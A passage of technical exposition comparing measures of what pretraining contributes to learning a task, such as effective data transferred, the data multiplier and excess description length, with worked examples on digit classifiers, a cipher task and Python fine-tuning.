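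One experiment compared small classifiers trained to recognise handwritten digits. A classifier using features from a network pretrained on photographs needed 3,395 examples to reach a loss of 0.1 nats, while one using raw pixels needed 31,936. Their surplus description lengths were 261 and 1,837 nats, respectively. Pretraining therefore reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 9.4 and the surplus description length by a factor of 7.

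EDL replaces the chosen target with whatever test loss the final model reaches, so it can be calculated for any dataset, including one too small for the model to reach a useful target. But EDL values for different dataset sizes have different reference points. A small EDL may mean that the model had little left to learn, or that it failed to learn much.

EDL also doesn't require training a network from scratch, so poor tuning of such a network can't distort it. It measures the information that fine-tuning still had to add, so unlike D_T, it doesn't estimate how much data pretraining saved. In the cipher example, pretraining saved almost a billion characters, but the network still had to learn which of 4 × 10^26 keys was in use. That takes about 88 bits, which is roughly the EDL an ideal learner would have.

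The two measures can rank tasks in opposite orders. This table adds invented losses to two of the earlier cases:

| | Telling whether a number is above 50 | A task with very varied cases |
|---|---|---|
| D_E | 200 examples | 100 million |
| D_F | 50 examples | 1 million |
| Data multiplier | 4 | 100 |
| Average first-pass loss | 0.4 bits | 3 bits |
| Final test loss | 0.1 bits | 2 bits |
| EDL | 15 bits | 1 million bits |

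The varied task looks more like a latent ability if we go by the data multiplier, but the number task does if we go by EDL. EDL is the better guide here, because 15 bits is too little to teach a model much, while a million bits can teach it a great deal. D_T is more useful to a company that pays for labels, though, since pretraining has saved it 99 million examples.

Even the 15 bits don't prove that the model could already compare numbers. A network trained from scratch learns this task from 200 yes-or-no answers, so its EDL is less than 200 bits if it starts by giving both answers equal probability and learns steadily. On a task this easy, a low EDL is convincing evidence of prior ability only if the from-scratch network has a much higher one. Checking this requires the from-scratch baseline that EDL was supposed to make unnecessary.

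The Python experiment shows how much the training procedure can affect EDL. For a network of 40 million parameters, the 2021 formula gives about 15 million characters of effective data when the fine-tuning set has one character, and 142 million when it has 300,000. With Kaplan's constants for web text, that increase lowers the loss from about 4.7 to 3.8 nats per token, or by 1.4 bits. At three characters per token, the larger fine-tuning set has 100,000 tokens, which would all fit in a single batch of the 2021 runs. Every first-pass loss would then be the loss before fine-tuning, and EDL would be about 140,000 bits.

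If the network instead learned everything it could from each token before predicting the next, its average loss during the first pass would be only about 0.09 bits above its final loss, and EDL would be about 9,000 bits. D_T is about 142 million characters in both cases, because the final loss is the same. As the dataset grows, EDL per token rises with one large batch, as in teaching, but slowly falls with token-by-token learning, as in eliciting, although the pretrained network and the Python data are the same.
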